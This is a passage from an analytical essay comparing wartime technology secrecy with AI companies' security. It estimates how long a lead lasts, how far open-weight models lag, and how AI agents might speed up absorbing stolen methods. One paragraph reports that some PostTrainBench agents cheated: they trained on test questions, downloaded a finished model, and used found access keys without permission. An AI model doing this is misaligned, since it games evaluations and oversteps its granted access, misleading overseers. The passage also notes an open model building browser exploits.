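The researchers denied wrongdoing in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. They also wrote that OpenAI's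 statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", and urged the company to keep its promise to allow outside monitors in.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, since the material that would settle it is presumably confidential. Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still tell it something the company meant to withhold, and reasonable people can disagree about which details are sensitive. A company can reduce this risk by writing down beforehand what its staff may tell each evaluator, and by letting someone outside the chain of command decide doubtful cases. RAND lists whistleblower protection as a security measure at level 2, and the dispute is a good reason to have it in place before adopting the stricter rules of level 3.

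Hendrycks and colleagues propose that AI companies share information about dismissed employees whom they have judged to be high security risks. This might stop a spy from finding similar work elsewhere, as Barr did when Western Electric hired him within a month of his dismissal by the army. But if a company listed a researcher after a disputed dismissal, other companies might reject that person before anyone independent had reviewed the evidence.

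## How far the wartime record applies to AI

A rival can work out a method for itself or get hold of somebody else's. Getting hold of it takes time too, because engineers still have to turn a drawing or a recipe into something that works. The first holder's lead ends when the faster route succeeds:

lead = the smaller of I and (K + A)

I is the time a rival takes to independently find the method or an equivalent and put it to use. K is the time until the method leaks, and A is the further time the rival needs to absorb it. A depends on the rival's absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, equipment and materials it already has.

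Suppose a rival would find a training method on its own in 12 months. If the method leaks after 2 months and the rival needs 6 more to get it working, the developer's lead is 8 months. Better security that delayed the leak by 6 months would lengthen the lead only to 12 months, because by then the rival would have found the method anyway. If the rival had better engineers and got the method working one month after the original leak, the lead would be 3 months.

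A rival who learns only that something works may start looking for it, as the Japanese army did after a newspaper credited penicillin with saving Churchill. A method can also lose its value while still secret if a better one replaces it.

### Wartime leads

The table applies this to penicillin, rubber and the magnetron. The end dates are rough because countries usually took many months to go from a few samples to steady output.

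| Method and rival | Holder had it working | How it reached the rival | Rival using it | Lead | What else slowed the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin in deep tanks, Germany | Autumn 1943 | Published papers and its own research | 1944, on a small scale | About a year or less | Official indifference, bombing, shortages |
| Penicillin in deep tanks, Japan | Autumn 1943 | American teacher, from November 1946 | March 1947, first pilot tank | About 3½ years | Bombing, shortages, defeat |
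| Buna S rubber, United States | By 1939 | Partly from IG Farben, 1938–39 | 1943, when it outproduced Germany | About 4 years | No demand before 1942, then shortages |
| Cavity magnetron, Germany | February 1940 | Crashed bomber, February 1943 | 1944, a few airborne radars | 4 to 5 years | Bombing, little experience with such short waves |

Nobody can tell how much of the lead came from the factors in the last column. Canada and Australia give a rough check for penicillin, since the Americans shared everything with them and nobody bombed their plants. They still took between six months and a little over a year, so part of Japan's delay would have remained even if Japan had known every American method in 1943.

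Only the magnetron's lead can be clearly divided into the time before the secret leaked and the time the Germans took to use it. The secret leaked after 36 months, and the Germans then needed another 11 to 23 months to put a few radars into aircraft. Bombing and the radar's other components caused most of that delay. The warning receiver, which mainly required knowing the wavelength, took only seven months.

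Some wartime lead times were also long partly because rivals made little effort to catch up, as with the Americans on rubber before Pearl Harbor and the Germans on penicillin before 1944. The Americans took four years to catch up on rubber, but only one to two if counted from Pearl Harbor. Several well-funded companies are already trying to train the best AI model, so the wartime figures probably overstate how long secrecy alone could protect a training method.

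### How far behind open-weight models are

AI companies do not announce when they adopt a method, so nobody can compile a similar table for AI. The nearest substitute is how long open-weight models take to match the test scores of closed models, which customers can use but not download.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the lag between open-weight and publicly available closed models at about three months. Raschka, who writes books on language models, took each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

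This kind of lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag later grew to 93 days. The lag at release has stayed in the same range for more than two years. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, Barry estimates that the lag is about twice as long in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model there was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests, and a shift of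 two or three points would move the estimate by a month or so.

Other measurements of the lag mostly fall between two and ten months and depend a good deal on the tests. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability during the first part of 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute measured 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 tests and puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers can train on questions like those in a public test, so its scores may overstate open-weight models' abilities.

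All of these figures measure capability rather than knowledge of methods. A rival can narrow the capability gap by distillation while learning little about the methods, or know all the methods and still fall behind for lack of chips. The figures also count from a closed model's public release, so they leave out the months in which the company may already have been using the model, or its methods, internally.

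A rough calculation shows that the capability lag reveals little about whether a rival has the leader's methods. RAND reports that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, while better methods have cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together they multiply effective computing by about 15 each year, or by about 3.9 in six months. A rival whose model is six months behind could therefore have the leader's methods and about a quarter of its computing power, or equally the same computing power and methods about 15 months out of date. The calculation assumes that capability follows effective computing smoothly, which is only roughly true, but no estimate of the lag in scores can distinguish these two cases.

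### The cost of being behind in method

If somebody did know that a rival was six months behind in method, the cost would be easy to estimate. When methods improve by a factor g each year, a rival m months behind needs

extra computing = g^(m/12)

times as much computing power as the leader to train an equally good model. At threefold a year, six months costs 3^0.5, or about 1.7 times the computing power.

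| Yearly gain from methods | 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| Threefold | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| Fourfold | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Eightfold | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |

The lowest rate is close to the estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The two highest come from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives fourfold or eightfold depending on which family of models it uses to relate computing to ability. Some of the ranges around those figures run from no gain to tenfold, so the middle rows are a more useful guide.

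A rival that is short of engineers but has plenty of chips could offset a six-month lead in method by using 1.7 times as much computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. A company whose own capacity grew at that rate would have 1.7 times as much after about seven months. A six-month lead is worth having, but a rival with money can buy enough capacity to offset it in roughly the time the lead lasts.

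### Chips and factories

A wartime government with the plans for a radar still needed the capacity to manufacture it. The Japan Radio Company, for example, had a good magnetron but not the factories to produce it in quantity. Computing power is a similar constraint in AI. It is scarce, expensive and slow to build, and a training recipe is useless without it. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. They cite analyses that found a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing used to train a model and its scores on standard tests, and note that leading AI companies spend far more on computing than on researchers or data.

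A correlation that strong suggests that method matters less than one might expect, but larger companies also adopt better methods, so it can't separate the effects of scale and method. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* separate them better. Most improvements to the transformer since 2017 saved about the same proportion of computing at every size the researchers tried. The transformer itself saved a larger proportion in larger runs, as did the later shift to smaller models trained on more text. The researchers estimate that all the methods found since 2012 cut the computing needed about 3,400-fold for a run of the size common among notable models in 2023, but less than 100-fold for a very small run.

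So the same method can be worth more than thirty times as much to a developer with many chips as to one with few. The small developer may not recognise its value, because an idea that helps only in large runs can look mediocre, or harmful, in a small test. A thief who tried such an idea on a modest cluster might discard it. The figure for large runs is an extrapolation, though, so the true difference could be smaller.

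Chips are easier to put to new uses than a factory is. The owners of the struggling Phillips butane plant could not turn it into an alcohol plant just by changing the recipe, but an AI company can change its recipe overnight and run the new one on the same chips. Toronto's penicillin plant took seven months to get from its building to its first batch, whereas Reflection AI pretrained all of Beam in less than four weeks. A penicillin factory must also make every dose, while a developer trains a model once and then copies it, though running the copies takes more chips.

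A country's total supply of chips is also an imperfect guide to how much computing its developers use to train their best models. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, roughly a sevenfold difference. If Chinese developers also trained their best models with one-seventh as much computing as American developers, a three-month lag in scores would mean that their methods were more than a year ahead, which is hard to believe. They probably concentrate their chips on a few large training runs, rent computing abroad, and close some of the remaining gap by distillation.

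The factory comparison fits well for a rival with hardly any chips, for whom a stolen method is like the magnetron in Japan. It fits poorly when the rival already has a large cluster, because that rival mostly avoids the wartime delays of building and adapting plants.

### Copies of code and copies of a plant

Wartime know-how tended to lose something in transfer. For example, Britain's magnetron drawings were out of date, and some German factories reached the Soviet Union without their blueprints. A copied program has every line of the original and runs the same way, so AI know-how looks much easier to steal in this respect.

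A perfect copy of the code does not guarantee the same model. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs vary even when nothing goes wrong, so nobody can fully predict the outcome. Few thieves would get all of the training data, which for a model like Beam runs to trillions of words and is much larger than the code.

Finding the right settings is also difficult, even for researchers in their own laboratories. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer when using an old, simple rule for updating its weights and batches of more than 128 examples. The field had long regarded that rule as inferior for transformers, but another group then found settings that almost closed the gap with the rules it preferred. A method can evidently look bad for years because people are using the wrong settings. Someone who only hears about a method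 does not learn the right settings, as a thief who takes the whole pipeline would.

Improvements also interfere with each other. In the same experiments, the savings from each improvement on its own multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but using all the improvements at once gave a factor of 7.9. A company that adds one stolen trick to its existing recipe should therefore expect less from it than the owner got. Similarly, a German radar maker got less from a British magnetron while its receivers were still designed for longer waves.

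A copy of the finished pipeline also leaves out most of how its developers arrived at it, unless the thief takes the logs of failed experiments too. AI companies keep these logs as files, which wartime factories often did not. *Athanor* (2026), a study of automated research on post-training, notes a similar gap in published reports, which usually describe the final recipe and not the search behind it. Someone with the pipeline, the data, the logs and similar chips could probably reproduce a model in months. The wartime record offers nothing comparable, since even the Americans, with a working magnetron and a telephone line to Wembley, had to make every part again.

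### Machines that supply the missing skill

Most people who stole or copied documents during and after the war had nobody who could make sense of them. AI systems that write code and run experiments might now fill that role, and they would shorten the time needed to use such documents for every rival at once.

Epoch AI's researchers asked GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, to attack the Firefox web browser. Bogaart and colleagues report that it built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. It started from patches, which are repairs to a program's code, before those repairs had reached users. A patch shows what the programmers fixed but not how to attack the flaw. GLM-5.3 thus used a document to build something that worked, without a teacher, which Collins's laser builders could not do.

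Training is a harder case, but AI agents can already do parts of it. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents ten hours on a single chip to improve a small language model for one test. It covered four models and seven tests, ranging from mathematics to health advice. The agents' versions generally scored lower than those released by the models' developers, which averaged 51.1 percent, but they did better in a few narrow cases. For example, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised one of Google's small models to 89 percent on a test of using software tools correctly.

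Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of making one, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. A company that used such an agent to reconstruct a stolen recipe would have to check its work. But the experiment is from March 2026, and several generations of models have come out since. By October, *Athanor* had presented a system in which an agent looks for a model's weaknesses, runs training experiments at scale and revises its recipe based on the results.

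The best evidence on the largest models comes from Anthropic. METR estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but with a wide margin. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the tests are analysed, and 1.4 times if other companies' models are also counted. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up.

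However, that help also goes to the leader. Anthropic's researchers have Anthropic's best models, including unreleased ones, while a rival has only what it can buy or download. If AI assistants doubled the pace at which the leader's methods improved, the yearly gain would rise from threefold to ninefold. A rival six months behind would then need three times the leader's computing power for the same result, up from 1.7 times. If the assistants also let the rival absorb methods twice as fast, cutting its lag to three months, it would again need 1.7 times as much. Whether AI research assistants help leaders or followers more depends on whether they speed up the leader's progress more than the rival's absorption of new methods, and nobody has measured their effect on absorption.

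The other reason for doubt is that a stolen pipeline does not include the judgement needed to design and interpret experiments, which is most of what a good AI researcher does. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, with about the same background a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

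Those tests covered one organisation's work, with one attempt at each task, so they are limited evidence. But they are consistent with the hacking result, where the machine could check within minutes whether an attack worked. A small training experiment can give a result within hours. A full-sized run takes weeks, so judgement about which idea to test still matters there.

For now, AI assistants probably weaken the wartime lesson most where thieves have detailed files and mainly need competent engineers to get them running. East Germany's Robotron spent years turning information about the IBM 360 into a computer it could manufacture. An able team with good AI agents and the source code might finish a software project of similar difficulty in a few weeks. The lesson applies more where the thief has only a sentence or a slide and must decide what to do with it.

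### Staff who can leave

If Collins was right that people carry what documents leave out, a comparison with wartime secrecy between enemies makes AI know-how look safer than it is. Know-how spreads most effectively when people move, and between enemies this happened only when governments captured people or recruited them after the surrender. A German engineer could not resign from Telefunken in 1942 and take a job at Bell Laboratories, but an AI researcher in San Francisco can join a competitor in the same city.

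The better wartime comparison for American AI companies may be the American tyre makers, who were on the same side and belonged to a common pool. Even they held back some know-how until they could patent it again. Easy contact within one country therefore does not end secrecy, though it probably means that secrets are kept for less time.

The position is more mixed between the United States and China. Some of the many Chinese researchers at American AI companies may one day work in China. But most Chinese developers cannot simply hire a team from Anthropic, because visas, pay, language and fear of prosecution discourage such moves. American companies also have legal reasons to be careful about what departing staff take with them. This situation resembles the Cold War more than the Second World War. Barr and Sarant's move to Prague shows that a few people with the right experience can matter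 a good deal.

The open-weight figures are a reason not to assume that staff turnover explains most of how quickly rivals catch up. If it did, American companies outside the leading group should catch up more easily than Chinese ones. Raschka instead found the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, three months further behind than the best Chinese one, although Amazon can recruit in the same cities as Anthropic and OpenAI and can buy as many chips as it can afford. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and Amazon may not have put its best people or its largest cluster into Ergo. Chinese developers may also have gained more from distillation.

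### A race with no surrender date

Wartime secrets had to last only until the war ended. Nearly all the American secrecy orders lapsed within months of victory, when it hardly mattered whether German chemists learned about Buna S. The time limit made secrecy bearable, because everybody expected to publish, patent and change jobs again. Nobody knows when competition over AI will end, or whether it will. A company that adopted RAND's strictest measures could not tell its researchers when they would be able to travel freely or talk about their work.

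In a war, one secret could be decisive, as when British aircraft hunted submarines with a radar that the submarine crews could not detect. In an open-ended race, the leader keeps finding new methods while old ones leak. If each method stays secret for six months on average, the leader stays about six months ahead, however many secrets it has lost. A single theft matters less than it did in the war, and anything that slows research matters more, because the lead consists of the leader's recent discoveries.

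This contrast is less sharp than it seems, since the wartime secrets mattered after the war too. The Soviet Union got most of the benefit of its stolen radar designs in peacetime, and American officials worried in 1944 about how their disclosures would affect trade. Governments were protecting know-how from future enemies as well as current ones, and some of the orders on nuclear inventions stayed in force for many years after the war.

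Aschenbrenner's argument for locking down the laboratories implies a different reply. If companies are close to building AGI, the race has something like an end point, and a lead of a few months then could matter more than a lead of years today. AI secrecy would have a limited term, as wartime secrecy did, and its drawbacks would be easier to justify. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year, which makes this argument harder to dismiss than it was in 2024.

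Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the stakes could be that high but conclude that secrecy would not be enough. They argue that a rival that expects to lose everything would turn to sabotage instead of waiting for the result. Nobody can currently defend data centres above ground against hypersonic missiles. Burying them would take years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and a rival could sabotage them during construction.

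Their account is a forecast of how governments will behave, and no government has yet attacked a data centre to stop a training run. Bombing stopped penicillin work in Germany and disrupted it in Japan, but the countries involved were already at war. A peacetime government would have to decide that a rival's AI project was worth starting a war over, based on whatever its spies could learn about research the rival was trying hard to hide.
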